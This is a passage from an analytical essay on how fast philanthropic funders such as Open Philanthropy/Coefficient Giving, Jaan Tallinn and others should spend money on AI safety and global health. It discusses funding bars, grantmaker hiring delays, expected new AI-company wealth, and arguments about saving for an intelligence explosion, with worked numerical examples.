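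The rankers were told to put first whichever of two grants they would make if they could make only one. That test doesn't quite suit a fixed budget, which does the most good if the money goes first to the grants with the highest impact per dollar. Someone who can make only one grant will prefer a very good $10 million project to a $50,000 project with slightly more impact per dollar. Karnofsky later agreed that impact per dollar was the better criterion, and he suspected that most of the rankers had used it anyway.

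The staff then estimated a yearly budget that would use up the longtermist capital in 20 to 50 years. They assumed that longtermist work would end up with 30 to 50 percent of Open Philanthropy's money, which Karnofsky considered conservative.

They divided the ranked list into tiers, with the best grants in tier 1, and added up the cost of funding everything down to each tier. After considering a few cut-offs, they agreed to fund everything in tier 4 or better. They would also fund a tier 5 grant under some conditions, for example if it took little time to investigate and the grantee understood that support might not continue. Karnofsky wrote that the choice involved "a heavy dose of intuition."

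About 40 percent of the money in Open Philanthropy's own longtermist grants from those 18 months was in tier 4 or better, and about 70 percent was in tier 5 or better. Karnofsky's best guess was that 55 percent, the midpoint, would have passed. Because that is a share of the money, it indicates little about how many grantees would have passed. In a comment, Haydn Belfield counted 142 longtermist grants since July 2021, worth about $235 million. The ten largest made up more than half of that total, and one grant of $38.9 million to the Center for Security and Emerging Technology made up a sixth.

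Benjamin Todd asked how far the bar had risen in expected value, perhaps two or three times. Karnofsky had no good answer, because he found it so hard to put numbers on the value of longtermist grants that he had ranked them instead. The logarithmic assumption gives a rough estimate. If a funder spends only 55 percent as much on the same set of opportunities, the last dollar is worth 1/0.55, or about 1.8 times, as much as before. That is close to the change in global health, where Open Philanthropy raised its bar from 1,100x–1,200x in July 2022 to slightly over 2,000x the next year. Unlike longtermist grantees, though, a global health charity could look up the new standard, roughly an extra year of healthy life for every $50, and compare its own program with it.

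The old bar had been low partly because of FTX. Berger's example was Open Philanthropy's grant for Wytham Abbey, an event space in Oxford. The staff had agreed to it when the Future Fund's large commitments made money look plentiful, and it would not have met the new bar. Open Philanthropy later asked the owner to sell. Berger thought he should have objected to the grant at the time, because the purchase damaged the reputation of people who had nothing to do with it. But he did not think that making grants that looked worse once expected funding fell by half was a mistake in itself. He argued that a funder with no such grants had been spending too cautiously before the fall.

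### A rate of about 4 percent

Karnofsky didn't publish a spending rate, but he said that spending under the new policy could roughly double before it reached the pace that would exhaust the capital in about 20 years. He put that pace at about 8 percent of the starting capital a year, assuming a 5 percent real return. So the current rate, s, was about 4 percent:

2s ≈ 8%

s ≈ 4%

This percentage is a share of the capital that the staff expected to go to longtermist work, so it depends on how they assumed capital would be split between causes. If grants equal 4 percent of that capital when longtermist work gets 40 percent of the total, the same grants would equal 5.3 percent if it got 30 percent and 3.2 percent if it got 50 percent.

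Belfield's count, which works out at $157 million a year, gives a rough check. If that was 4 percent of longtermist capital, the capital was about $3.9 billion. If longtermist capital was 30 to 50 percent of Open Philanthropy's total, the total was $8–13 billion. That is plausible after a fall of about half, since Cook and Corlouer put the total at $17.8 billion in 2021 and Todd put it at $22.5 billion.

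A funder that spends 4 percent and earns 5 percent gets slowly richer, so the new policy would not have used up the money in 20 years, or even in 50. But Karnofsky expected spending to rise. He described the policy as a bet that good opportunities would grow faster than capital for a few years and then at about the same rate. In the long run he wanted to be on pace to spend everything within about 20 years, and he hoped other funders would have arrived by then.

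Karnofsky expected longtermist funding to stay level or grow in the coming years despite the higher bar, because so many good projects had lost their other support. Nearly half of the old grants would have failed to meet the new bar, but the money for such grants could go to better projects that the Future Fund would otherwise have paid for. He still expected to end support for more grantees than usual, and said Open Philanthropy generally tried to give them time to plan.

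### Why there was no formal model

Karnofsky still thought the ideal way to set the bar was to estimate the value per dollar of present and future grants. He and others had tried this, but the attempts "haven't produced action recommendations that I believe/understand enough" to override his less formal conclusions. He didn't think the approach was hopeless, but he thought that doing it well enough to change decisions would take far more time than anyone had yet put in, and he preferred to have the staff find and evaluate grants.

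The method Karnofsky used instead still involved a little arithmetic. The annuity formula gave a range of budgets, and the ranking showed what each would buy. Neither could determine which budget in the range to choose, and Karnofsky did not explain why he used 20 and 50 years to calculate the range.

Bogdan Ionut Cirstea questioned those numbers in the comments. Many people, including Open Philanthropy's Ajeya Cotra, had shortened their AI timelines, so Cirstea asked why the funder wouldn't consider spending at least its AI money over 5 to 10 years. Robi Rahman added that it made no sense to plan to spread grants over 50 years if AGI would arrive in 20. Paying out the capital over ten years would mean spending about 13 percent of it annually, more than three times the rate Karnofsky had described.

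Karnofsky replied in March that a plan to spend the money in less than 20 years might be wrong even for someone whose median date for transformative AI was well under 20 years away. Funders might want extra money for a "crunch time" shortly before it arrived, he said, because they would understand the situation much better by then. He thought even a 10 to 25 percent chance of a later date was some reason not to spend everything soon. Faster spending would make sense if the grants available under a lower bar were good enough, but after looking over the ranking he didn't think they were. Cook agreed and said the reply matched his own models in which a "fire alarm" gives funders time to spend much of their remaining money.

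The first two reasons justify keeping some money back, but spending 4 percent a year keeps back nearly all of it. At that rate, with a 5 percent return, the funder would have 13 percent more money after ten years than at the start. Even if it doubled its spending immediately, it would still have 62 percent of its starting money after ten years. The case for spending so little therefore depends heavily on the third reason, that further grants were not worth making. Karnofsky based that judgment on his own reading of a list that outsiders could not see.

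### The secret tiers

The commenter weeatquince, who worked with the charity incubator Charity Entrepreneurship, asked Open Philanthropy to publish the whole tiered list. GiveWell already published its assessments of global health charities and had invited criticism of them. A public list would show founders which longtermist projects were likely to get money, help other donors fill gaps, and let outsiders point out mistakes. The incubator found it harder to start biosecurity charities than health charities, partly because it didn't know what a longtermist funder would pay for.

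Another commenter, Aleks_K, replied that people would treat the tier of one grant as a verdict on the whole organization. Aleks_K added that they would also misread the bar for funding, because the public information about a grant is often only a small part of what the grantmaker knew. Belfield estimated that even asking permission would mean contacting 100 to 120 grantees, many of whom would want to dispute their ranking first. The leaders of Rethink Priorities and Lightcone said they would be happy to have their tiers published. Jonas Vollmer of the Atlas Fellowship made the same offer, then withdrew the suggestion because he expected people to misinterpret the results.

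A commenter named Jason suggested treating each grant's tier as accurate only to within one tier either way, because the staff had compiled the ranking quickly. The bar fell between tiers 4 and 5, and tier 5 held about 30 percent of the money. If Jason was right, then for a large part of the portfolio the ranking could not reliably separate grants that would pass automatically from those that would pass only under conditions.

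Several people asked for grantees to be told their own tier in private, and Vollmer still wanted this. Most of the objections to publication don't apply to it. Peter Wildeford of Rethink Priorities understood that Open Philanthropy was not doing it. Karnofsky explained that he could not describe the bar more exactly in public because it was defined by comparison with particular grants that the staff knew well, so describing it without those grants would have meant little.

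### The bar after the recovery

By March 2024, Open Philanthropy's assets had regained about half of their losses, leaving them about 25 percent below their level at the end of 2021. An internal review had also concluded that more of its additional spending should go to catastrophic risks if staff could find good enough grants. Open Philanthropy kept its higher bar for grants because Berger wanted to avoid the "rashness and profligacy" of some of the spending in the FTX years, but it aimed to double its catastrophic-risk grants over the next few years.

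The recovery from 50 to 75 percent of the 2021 level increased capital by half. Berger reported that grants for catastrophic risks had not grown much in 2023, so a spending rate of 4 percent in January 2023 would have fallen to about 2.7 percent by March 2024 if the longtermist share of capital stayed the same. Doubling the grants would then raise the rate only to 5.3 percent, well short of the 20-year pace.

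How soon spending could double depended on the supply of good projects. Berger estimated that opportunities above the bar had been growing by around 50 percent a year, though perhaps more slowly recently. At 50 percent a year, they would double in about 21 months. If growth stopped, Open Philanthropy would have to lower its bar or give the money to another cause, and Berger wrote that it had not decided which.

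### Tallinn's rule

Jaan Tallinn had a rule that adjusted his minimum giving without a review. In *Jaan Tallinn’s Philanthropic Pledge*, he made a commitment for 2020 to 2024 that depended on the price of ether (ETH), the cryptocurrency of the Ethereum network:

minimum grants in a year = 20,000 × the lowest price of ether in that year

He counted only "endpoint grants," which exclude money given to organizations that pass it on to others. In effect, he promised to give away at least 20,000 ether a year, valued at the lowest price. If he owned 400,000 ether, that would be 5 percent of his holdings at that price. He didn't tie the number to the size of his fortune, so his spending rate can't be worked out from the pledge.

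Tallinn gave more than the minimum in the years for which these figures are available:

| Year | Lowest ether price | Minimum | Given |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | about $110 | about $2 million | $4.3 million |
| 2021 | $718.11 | $14.4 million | $22 million |
| 2023 | $1,190.03 | $23.8 million | $44 million |
| 2024 | $2,100.00 | $42 million | $51 million |

The figures come from *Jaan Tallinn’s 2020 Philanthropy Overview*, *Jaan Tallinn’s 2021 Philanthropy Overview*, *Jaan Tallinn’s 2023 Philanthropy Overview* and *Jaan Tallinn’s 2024 Philanthropy Overview*. The 2020 price and minimum follow from his statement that he gave about twice what he had promised.

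Using the year's lowest price made the rule cautious in a boom. Ether reached about $4,800 in November 2021, making 20,000 ether worth $96 million, but the minimum for that year was based on the price in early January. The rule also softened the effect of the crash that followed. Ether fell below $1,000 in June 2022 but stayed above its 2021 low, so Tallinn's minimum rose in the same year that Open Philanthropy had to pause its grants. A longer crash would have lowered the minimum. Within a year it could only fall, because only a new low changed it.

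A price rule can't determine whether there are enough good projects to fund. In his 2021 report, Tallinn wrote that SFF's grant process could not handle the amounts he would owe if ether held its price, and that he might later count a separate large project toward his giving. The rule also didn't depend on AI timelines. When the pledge ended, a commenter asked whether he had a plan for the final years before AGI. Tallinn replied that he had "no plan" because his timelines were very uncertain. He added that even if he knew money would stop mattering in two years, it wasn't obvious what to spend it on.

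## Hiring grantmakers and finding enough to fund

Like SFF, Open Philanthropy struggled for several years to process enough AI safety grants. Before the money is spent, staff have to find and assess projects and approve grants, and the grantees then have to hire people who can use it. A funder that decides to double its giving may need a year or two to do it.

### A team that shrank to one

Around 2020, Open Philanthropy's program for technical AI safety research had three grantmakers and half of a fourth person's time. All three left in 2021, including Nick Beckstead, who later became the Future Fund's chief executive. For a while nobody ran the program. Karnofsky handled the larger grants and a colleague handled the smaller ones, until both moved to other work.

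Ajeya Cotra wrote in *New roles on my team* (2023) that she took over in late 2022 and spent her first months on emergency grants to people who had lost Future Fund money. Until October 2023 she was the only person working mainly on technical AI safety. The program recommended about $25 million in 2022 and a similar amount in the first ten months of 2023, and Cotra thought this could "pretty readily double or more" with more staff. She had not had time to open an application form or get to know academics who might work on safety.

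Those sums were still considerably larger than in the previous several years, when the program had more staff. One person can grant a lot of money but will miss many good projects and have little time to check what the grants achieved.

The team that funded AI policy work also hired late. Luke Muehlhauser had led it since about 2019, but he was unsure of its strategy and didn't want to hire people whose jobs might soon disappear. In Open Philanthropy's *AMA* (2023), a question-and-answer session on the EA Forum, he called this a mistake and said he should have started hiring by 2021. By 2022 he had far more work than he could do. He then hired three people without advertising publicly, and the larger team was still turning down opportunities "constantly."

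The pattern was the same across the whole catastrophic-risk portfolio. Grants grew more than sevenfold between 2019 and 2022 while program staff only doubled, according to Berger, so each person handled about three and a half times as much money.

### The 2023 hiring round

In September 2023 Open Philanthropy advertised more than 20 jobs on its catastrophic-risk teams. It said the teams had turned down promising projects because they had no time to investigate them, and were probably allocating tens of millions of dollars less well than they could with more time (Open Philanthropy, 2023).

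Because of the shortage, staff also had to limit their research on the value of Open Philanthropy's last dollar, which helps explain why the longtermist budget had no formal model.

The announcement compared grantmaking with donating. If an investigation stops a funder from giving $200,000 to a project that would achieve nothing, it does as much good as a new $200,000 donation. By the same logic, a grantmaker who makes a $25 million portfolio 1 percent more effective adds $250,000 of value a year.

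Hiring was slow. By late October about 50 people had applied for the technical jobs and 100 for the policy jobs, though many applicants wait until the deadline. Open Philanthropy said its hiring process often took two to three months. Two staff members said that in earlier rounds, without the top few candidates, it would probably have hired far fewer people or no one. One of them, Eli Rose, guessed that the hiring bar had been somewhat too high. In late March 2024, six months after the announcement, Berger reported that the round was almost over and would produce 10 to 15 hires.

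Hiring grantmakers can also make it harder to find good grantees. One participant in the session had heard leaders of other organizations complain that their best candidates kept choosing Open Philanthropy. Its staff replied that they couldn't easily compare the value of a job there with the alternatives.

### From $46 million to $157 million

Open Philanthropy grew from just over 100 people to nearly 150 during 2024, but its technical AI safety program still lacked a senior specialist. Cotra moved to tracking AI progress, and a search for an experienced outside hire failed. Peter Favaloro took over the program late in the year. Technical AI safety grants totaled $46 million in 2024, and about $25 million went to tests of what AI agents can do.

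Berger (2025), in *Our Progress in 2024 and Plans for 2025*, admitted that spending had been "too slow" and that the team was "now playing catchup." He blamed the difficulty of hiring qualified senior people and disappointment with the results of earlier technical grants. Better AI models had made safety experiments more useful, but staff had been too slow to change their minds. Hiring more people might not have fixed that, although a larger team might have noticed the change sooner.

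The program then tried to attract more applicants. Open Philanthropy's *A Call for AI Safety Research* invited proposals in early 2025, with a detailed list of research directions and a plan to give at least $40 million within a few months. Open Philanthropy also changed its approval process for these grants so that the team could move faster. The funder's technical AI safety giving reached $157 million that year, 3.4 times the 2024 total, across more than 200 grants, according to Coefficient Giving. The average grant was less than $800,000. The $111 million increase was about 60 percent of the growth in the funder's total AI giving.

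The new leader, the call for proposals and the faster approvals all came within months of each other, so their separate effects are hard to measure. Better AI models had also made more research possible. But the speed of the increase suggests that a lack of good projects was not the main reason for low spending in 2024. This inference assumes the new grants were good, and in March 2025 Berger said it was not yet clear how the expansion would turn out.

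None of these accounts mentions a timing model. Berger said it was an open question whether Open Philanthropy should advise Good Ventures to spend "significantly faster" now that transformative AI seemed closer. A major consideration was whether Open Philanthropy's staff could find projects that would use the money quickly and well. A timing model would have needed that answer as an input.

### Larger grants now or new organizations later

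In March 2026, grantmakers' time was still scarce. In his letter for Coefficient Giving, Berger wrote that staff could use it to give more to existing grantees or to help create organizations able to spend much larger sums in 2027 and 2028. Creating an organization takes far more work per dollar at first, but he thought it could be more valuable in the end. Many of the funder's best grants had required staff to first recruit a founder or effectively build the organization themselves.

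Judging each grant by the value of its next dollar can make a grantmaker who spends six months looking for a founder seem less productive than a colleague who renews large grants, because the search may lead to no grants in that time. Berger expected some teams to concentrate on existing grantees and others on new organizations. He warned that AI giving might not "increase dramatically in 2026," and said he would prioritize longer-term growth if he had to choose.

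His warning now looks too cautious, since the $1 billion expected for 2026 is more than double the 2025 total.

Some of the growth comes from larger grants to existing grantees. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, reported a $36 million grant to Redwood Research, a safety research group that Open Philanthropy already funded when Karnofsky handled the larger grants. That grant equals more than three-quarters of what Open Philanthropy gave to technical AI safety in 2024.

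Coefficient Giving is also trying to create new grantees. In September 2026, its *Project Tailwind* invited founders to start ambitious AI safety projects. Any organizations that result will probably need most of their money in later years.

Split among the 43 people on its AI-focused teams, $1 billion is about $23 million each. That is close to the $25 million Cotra was handling alone when she said her program was severely short of staff. The workloads may differ, because large renewals take less time per dollar, but spending has grown about as fast as the teams.

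A funder can move much faster when another organization finds the grants, as in global health. *$3.5 Billion in Additional Commitments to GiveWell's Recommendations for 2027–2028* (Reid, 2026) announced new money that brings Coefficient Giving's commitments through GiveWell to $4.5 billion over three years. GiveWell's researchers do most of the work of choosing the grants. AI safety has no outside grantmaker of that size. Berger also doubted that giving money to other grantmakers saves much effort overall, since it partly just moves the staff to another organization.

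### Seventy hires and AI companies' pay

Coefficient Giving planned to hire about 70 people in 2026 across all its causes, equal to nearly half its staff at the end of 2024. It had also lost three experienced researchers who worked on broad AI strategy, Cotra, Tom Davidson and Joe Carlsmith, in 2025. Berger wanted people who could turn such research into plans for grants, and said that rebuilding an AI research team might be a priority for the year.

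In 2023 Open Philanthropy aimed to pay at the 75th percentile of a salary survey of large foundations and did not try to match technology companies. It acknowledged that some nonprofit safety researchers earned more than its grantmakers, and it promised a separate pay scale for technical staff. By 2026 some of the people it wanted to hire could earn millions of dollars a year at AI companies, and they thought safety work there might do about as much good as grantmaking. Berger said Coefficient Giving would not match those offers but might raise its pay.

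Coefficient Giving's job advertisement *Grantmakers & Senior Generalists, Global Catastrophic Risks* gave a pay range of $151,800 to $319,500. Someone who took the job over a $1 million offer from an AI company would earn at least two-thirds less. Other foundations may soon compete for the same people. Sharp's *Building the Talent Market to Meet New Philanthropic Ambitions* describes "rising talent scarcity" in philanthropy as new AI wealth arrives.

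### What a hiring delay does to the best schedule

The technical program advertised for staff in September 2023, but its giving didn't rise sharply until 2025. A simple example shows why a delay of one or two years matters.

Suppose a funder has $1 billion to spend on AI safety over five years. Ignore investment returns, count each year equally, and let the value of a year's spending be its logarithm. If the funder could spend any amount at once, the best plan would be $200 million a year. But its current staff can handle only $100 million, and new staff need one or two years before they can handle more. The best plans are then as follows, in millions of dollars:

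| | No delay | One-year delay | Two-year delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year 1 | 200 | 100 | 100 |
| Year 2 | 200 | 225 | 100 |
| Years 3–5, each | 200 | 225 | 267 |
| Spent by the end of year 2 | 400 | 325 | 200 |

To put a price on the delay, find the smaller fortune, X, that would do as much good with no delay. For a one-year delay:

5 × ln(X/5) = ln(100) + 4 × ln(225) = 26.27

X = 957

The one-year delay is therefore as bad as losing $43 million. For a two-year delay, X is 901, so the equivalent loss is $99 million. The second year of delay does more harm than the first because the funder has to move even more money into the remaining years, when each extra dollar does less.

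A model without the delay is most wrong about the early years. If AGI arrived after two years instead of five, the funder would have spent only half of what the model assumed. The model also sets the hiring target too low. A funder that followed it would recruit enough people to handle $200 million a year, when it needed enough to handle $267 million a year after the two-year delay, and would finish with $200 million unspent.

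Cook and Corlouer's model has this flaw, and the error is probably largest in their cases with a 2030 median for AGI, where the recommended early spending is fastest.

Hiring early is cheap by comparison. If one grantmaker can handle $25 million a year, doubling capacity from $100 million to $200 million takes four more people. At the top of the advertised pay range, employing them for a year before the money is available costs about $1.3 million. That is worth paying to avoid a $43 million loss even if the chance that the funder will need them is only about 3 percent. This estimate excludes the time senior staff spend on recruiting and training, and good candidates may not be available at that salary. Still, the cost would have to be many times higher before waiting for a firm budget made sense.

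Grantees add a further delay. If a new organization needs another year to find a founder and staff, a funder that wants to give it $20 million in 2028 may have to hire the grantmaker in 2025 or 2026.

### The donors' attention

Even with enough money and staff, Open Philanthropy needed its donors' agreement. Moskovitz and Tuna had left many decisions to the staff, but in March 2024 Berger wrote that the donors had become more involved and that more decisions would reflect their views.

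Later that year Good Ventures withdrew from several small areas that together received less than 5 percent of its annual grants, and stopped expanding into new causes by default. It said it had grown so quickly that its work "has stretched us too thin," and that it had not allowed for the time its leaders needed to understand each new area. Good Ventures, not Open Philanthropy's staff, made the decision, and acknowledged that it was probably giving up significant opportunities to do good.

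Berger discussed the decision in *An update from Good Ventures* on the EA Forum. The areas Good Ventures would not fund included research on whether AI systems could have experiences that matter morally. Staff would also apply a higher bar to any grant that might take up the donors' limited time.

In the comments, Moskovitz said energy, attention, stress and political influence were "more finite than capital." Small grants can use up a lot of these. He gave the example of insect welfare, which cost little, but he still wasn't convinced it deserved money that could help chickens, cows or pigs. He also worried about political retaliation for other work he funded. He wrote that money had felt almost unlimited during the expansion, and everyone had assumed the other resources were too.

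Oliver Habryka, who runs the AI safety organization Lightcone Infrastructure, objected that Good Ventures was blacklisting particular methods and communities, not just narrowing its priorities. He expected this to drive away talented people and other donors. Moskovitz replied that he had tried and failed to make finer distinctions between grants, and that he could not avoid responsibility for what grantees did. He preferred to leave some value "on the table." Another commenter pointed out that most of the bad press over the previous year had concerned areas Good Ventures was still funding. Moskovitz thought bad publicity was too narrow an explanation.

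The withdrawal probably had little effect on the overall pace of giving, because the areas were small and Good Ventures still planned to increase its grants. It may even have helped the main AI safety programs, since Moskovitz wanted to give them more attention. The effect was much larger for the affected grantees, who depended on a donor with limited attention. No timing model includes such limits. In October 2025 Good Ventures partly reversed the decision and agreed to consider research on AI systems' moral status again, along with a wider range of right-of-center AI policy work. Open Philanthropy did not consider this a large change, because by then it could also take projects to other donors.

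## Allowing for money that may arrive later

If a funder expects other donors to put large sums into the same causes in a few years, it should spend more before then, because those donors will fund many of the best projects and the money it saves will do less good. In July 2026, Coefficient Giving multiplied its commitment to GiveWell for this reason, expecting much more money for global health in the coming years. That same month, however, MacAskill advised large donors to save most of their money.

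### A two-year example

Suppose a funder has $100 million to spend over two years, earns no interest, and measures the good done in each year by the logarithm of total spending. It expects other donors to bring $60 million to the same cause in the second year. If it spends x million dollars in the first year, the total value is

ln(x) + ln(100 − x + 60)

This is highest when both years get the same amount, which happens when x is 80. The funder should spend $80 million in the first year and $20 million in the second, when the others add their $60 million.

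If the others never come, the cause gets $80 million and then only $20 million. A smaller budget X, split evenly, would have done as much good if

(X/2)² = 80 × 20

X = 80

The mistake therefore does as much harm as losing 20 percent of the budget. A funder errs in the other direction if it splits its money evenly and the others do come. The two years then get $50 million and $110 million, which does as much good as $148 million split evenly (2 × √(50 × 110)). This mistake is equivalent to losing about 7 percent of the $160 million total.

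The table gives the loss from each plan, in dollars wasted:

| Funder's spending in years 1 and 2 | Others come | Others don't come |
|---|---|---|
| $50 million, $50 million | $12 million | $0 |
| $59 million, $41 million | $6 million | $2 million |
| $80 million, $20 million | $0 | $20 million |

The middle plan is best if the others have a 50 percent chance of coming. They would then bring $30 million on average, and a funder certain of getting $30 million should spend $65 million in the first year. An uncertain funder should spend less than that, because running short in the second year does more harm than having too much. Spending $80 million in the first year does better than an even split only if the funder is at least about 75 percent sure that the others will come.

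These mistakes do less damage when returns diminish more slowly. If n is 0.375, Open Philanthropy's figure for GiveWell's charities, the best plan is still $80 million and $20 million, but spending that way when no other donors arrive is equivalent to losing only 7.5 percent of the budget. Betting on future donors is therefore riskier in AI safety, where the funder initially assumed an n of about 1, than for GiveWell's charities.

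### From $175 million to $1 billion

Coefficient Giving made this kind of bet in global health. On July 23, 2026, it raised its 2026 commitment to GiveWell's recommendations from $175 million to $1 billion and lowered its global health funding bar from about 2,000x to about 1,000x. A health grant can now qualify if it saves a year of healthy life for up to $100, where the limit was previously $50.

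The most important reason was that it expected more money later, from both Good Ventures and other donors. Its modeling generally suggested that global health funders do the most good when they smooth their funding over time, so that each year's best opportunities get money. It wanted to give some of the money sooner because saving a life would cost more once more donors were supporting similar programs. Grantees also need time to hire staff and expand into new regions before they can use much larger sums.

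A secondary reason was rapid progress in AI. Berger and his colleague Otis Reid have different AI timelines, but Coefficient Giving and Good Ventures generally expect that transformative AI, if handled safely, could make the world much richer and reduce the need for global health giving. In that case, they would do more good by spending a fixed global health budget sooner.

The third reason was that Good Ventures had long preferred to spend faster, and Coefficient Giving deferred to that preference more once it expected more funding. On AI safety, Coefficient Giving wrote only that it was "continuing to rapidly scale" its work on transformative AI, without giving a budget, funding bar or spending rate.

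GiveWell got so much of the increase partly because its funding bar was higher. Coefficient Giving's new bar of 1,000x is roughly 4.5x on GiveWell's scale, while GiveWell had lowered its own bar only from 8x to 6x. Until the two bars are equal, the same money does more good if it moves from the funder with the lower bar to the one with the higher bar. If GiveWell doesn't lower its bar further, Coefficient Giving may raise its own or give GiveWell more.

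The size of the increase fits Open Philanthropy's published returns curve for GiveWell's charities, on which halving the bar multiplies the best gift by about 6.3, from $175 million to $1.1 billion. But that curve looks much too flat for a single year. *Scaling Our Impact, With Support From a $1 Billion Commitment* (2026) estimated that GiveWell's lower bar might add about $90 million to its 2026 grants, out of a total near $1 billion. On the published curve, cutting the bar from 8x to 6x should have more than doubled the total. GiveWell had made $418 million in grants in 2025, and most of its growth seems to have come from other changes. Its research team had grown from 38 to 79 people in two years and was looking for larger grants to make.

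Coefficient Giving's commitment alone would pay for nearly all the grants GiveWell expected to make in 2026. Since GiveWell has other donors, it will probably carry some of the money into later years, as it did in 2021. The decision may therefore have changed when the money was promised more than when it will be spent, although a firm promise lets GiveWell and its grantees start hiring.

Coefficient Giving described the $1 billion as a one-off surge and warned that the funding it was counting on might well never arrive. But it later committed $3.5 billion for 2027 and 2028, an average of $1.75 billion a year, so the surge was the start of a larger increase. This leaves the funder more exposed if the expected money doesn't come.

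### $400 billion that depends on two companies

Most of the expected money comes from Anthropic and OpenAI. In *What should we do about all this AI money?*, a July 2026 Asterisk conversation with the Stanford political theorist Rob Reich, Berger estimated that the OpenAI Foundation and donors with Anthropic wealth held perhaps $400 billion in philanthropic assets at current valuations. Roughly half of this was in the foundation. He thought they might plausibly give away about 10 percent a year, or $40 billion, about five times what the Gates Foundation spends. He stressed that both numbers were highly uncertain.

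Reich thought the estimate could be far too high or far too low. After earlier booms, wealthy people tended to give only 1 to 1.5 percent a year, which on $400 billion would be $4 billion to $6 billion. He worried that wealth advisers would steer new donors into donor-advised funds, which give an immediate tax deduction but set no deadline for passing the money to charities. Berger replied that such funds pay out around 20 percent a year on average, and Reich countered that this average includes accounts that stay untouched for a lifetime. On the other hand, donors who expect AGI within ten years might feel compelled to give much more than 10 percent a year.

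Only some of this money will go to AI safety, and nobody knows how much. If the share were 5 percent, the field would get an extra $2 billion a year at a 10 percent annual payout, or $200 million at a 1 percent payout. The main AI safety funders expected to give about $1.6 billion in 2026, so new donors might increase the field's funding by an eighth or more than double it. Berger expected historically large increases in AI safety giving. If he is right, the argument for spending before the new donors arrive is stronger in AI safety than in global health.

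So far the gifts are small next to these fortunes. The OpenAI Foundation pledged to give away $1 billion by the end of 2026, about 0.5 percent of its half of the $400 billion. Berger suspected that it would eventually become a private foundation, which would have to pay out 5 percent a year, or around $10 billion. Anthropic's co-founders have pledged to donate 80 percent of their wealth, with no set yearly amount. Anthropic listed its shares only in November 2026, and insiders usually can't sell for several months after a listing, so much of this money may not reach charities until well into 2027 or later.

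The new donors will also make their own choices, and Berger expected them to give well under half of the money on the advice of organizations like Coefficient Giving. A funder that spends early because it expects them to fund later work is guessing what they will support as well as how much they will have. If they prefer to build universities or cure diseases, the AI safety projects it had counted on them to support will still need money.

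Anthropic's and OpenAI's values could also fall together, since both depend on demand for AI. A crash would shrink Moskovitz and Tuna's Anthropic stake just as the other donors failed to appear. Suppose the funder in the two-year example had kept $50 million in AI shares for the second year. If the shares halved and the others stayed away, the cause would have $25 million that year instead of the $110 million the funder had hoped for. Open Philanthropy went through something similar in 2022, when its assets fell by half and the expected FTX money vanished.

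A funder can limit this risk by selling AI shares and buying assets less closely tied to them. Spending early also helps, because money that a grantee has already used can't be lost in a crash. But organizations that grew on early grants would need support when money was scarcest.

A crash would probably do less damage to AI safety than to global health. It might mean that AI progress had slowed, which would give safety researchers more time. In global health, a slowdown would mean less money while poverty stayed as widespread as before. Coefficient Giving's first two reasons for the $1 billion can fail together, because disappointing AI progress would remove both the future donors and the rapid growth expected to make later giving less necessary.

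### Waiting for a century or for a few years

In 2021 Founders Pledge set up the Patient Philanthropy Fund, which invests donations to spend when they will do the most good, possibly centuries from now. At a real return of 5 percent, money takes about 94 years to grow a hundredfold. With Trammell's figure of a 0.5 percent yearly risk of losing the money or its purpose, the fund has a 62 percent chance of lasting that long.

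MacAskill thinks a donor might get the same return in a few years. He is now a senior research fellow at Forethought, a group that studies how to prepare for advanced AI. He now argues that large donors should save most of their money to spend during an *intelligence explosion*, a period in which AI takes over research and greatly speeds it up. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) suggested that such a period could bring a century of technological progress in a few years. MacAskill and his colleague Tom Davidson discussed saving for this period in Forethought's *Should Philanthropists Save Their Money for the Intelligence Explosion?*, a podcast episode from July 30, 2026, and called the idea early-stage research.

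A week later, Manifund published a reply by Carol N (2026), *Contra MacAskill on saving money for the intelligence explosion*. According to the reply, MacAskill estimated in a draft that a large donor might want to give 5 percent of its current philanthropic budget before the end of 2029. Manifund's own figure was 30 to 50 percent.

If "budget" means the donor's whole charitable fortune, spending 5 percent of it over the remaining three years and five months is about 1.5 percent a year, while Manifund's range is 9 to 15 percent. With a fortune of $20 billion, MacAskill's donor would give $1 billion by 2030, and Manifund's would give $6 billion to $10 billion. Coefficient Giving's 2026 commitment to GiveWell alone would use up the $1 billion.

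MacAskill thinks donors should keep giving now. He sees good opportunities worth perhaps hundreds of millions of dollars a year, and thinks the best will often be projects that help donors give more, faster and more effectively during the explosion. Forethought also says the case for waiting is much weaker for small donors, presumably because they can fund excellent projects without running out of them.

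### When a tenfold return isn't enough

MacAskill and Davidson think a donor who takes transformative AI seriously should expect their investments to grow, plausibly 10 to 100 times, and that market prices don't yet reflect this. Even a tenfold return by the end of 2029 would mean roughly doubling the money every year. One reader of Manifund's post objected that anyone who could reliably beat the market by that much should be running a trading firm.

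Carol N accepted that returns might be very high but argued that they wouldn't help much, because future donors already hold AI shares too. Suppose a donor could give $1 billion this year, which would be half of all philanthropic funding, and others have enough AI wealth to give $100 billion a year once they can sell. If AI shares rise tenfold first, the donor would have $10 billion, but the others could give $1 trillion a year, so the donor's share of funding would fall from 50 percent to about 1 percent. If the others started with the $40 billion a year that Berger considered plausible, the donor's share would still fall to about 2.4 percent.

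Both sides leave out how quickly returns to giving diminish, and the answer depends heavily on it. Let F be what all donors together spend on a cause today, and G what they would spend during the explosion at today's share prices. Everyone's investments grow by a factor R, and AI lets each dollar buy A times as much work. A dollar spent today is worth F^(−n). A dollar saved buys RA units of work, when all donors together are buying RAG units, so it is worth

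RA × (RAG)^(−n) = (RA)^(1 − n) × G^(−n)

Waiting does more good if this is larger than F^(−n), which means

(RA)^(1 − n) > (G/F)^n

When n is 1, the left side is 1 regardless of how high the returns are or how cheap AI labor becomes. Waiting is then worthwhile only if donors' spending on the cause during the explosion, valued at today's share prices, would be lower than their spending now. Carol N assumes that a donor's impact is proportional to its share of total funding, which amounts to setting n to 1.

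MacAskill's case can succeed if returns diminish more slowly. Suppose investments grow tenfold, each dollar buys ten times as much, and other donors would give 100 times as much as now at today's share prices. Then RA and G/F are both 100, and saving a dollar does as much good as spending it today when n is 0.5. Saving does about three times as much good as spending when n is 0.375, and spending does about six times as much good as saving when n is 0.7.

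Open Philanthropy's assumption of n near 1 for research and advocacy therefore favors spending on AI safety now. Its lower figure for GiveWell's charities would favor waiting, except that AI research labor does little to make bed nets cheaper and a much richer world might not need them. The formula weights the two periods equally, so MacAskill could still be right about AI safety if a given amount of work did far more good during the explosion than before it.

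### What a donor could still change

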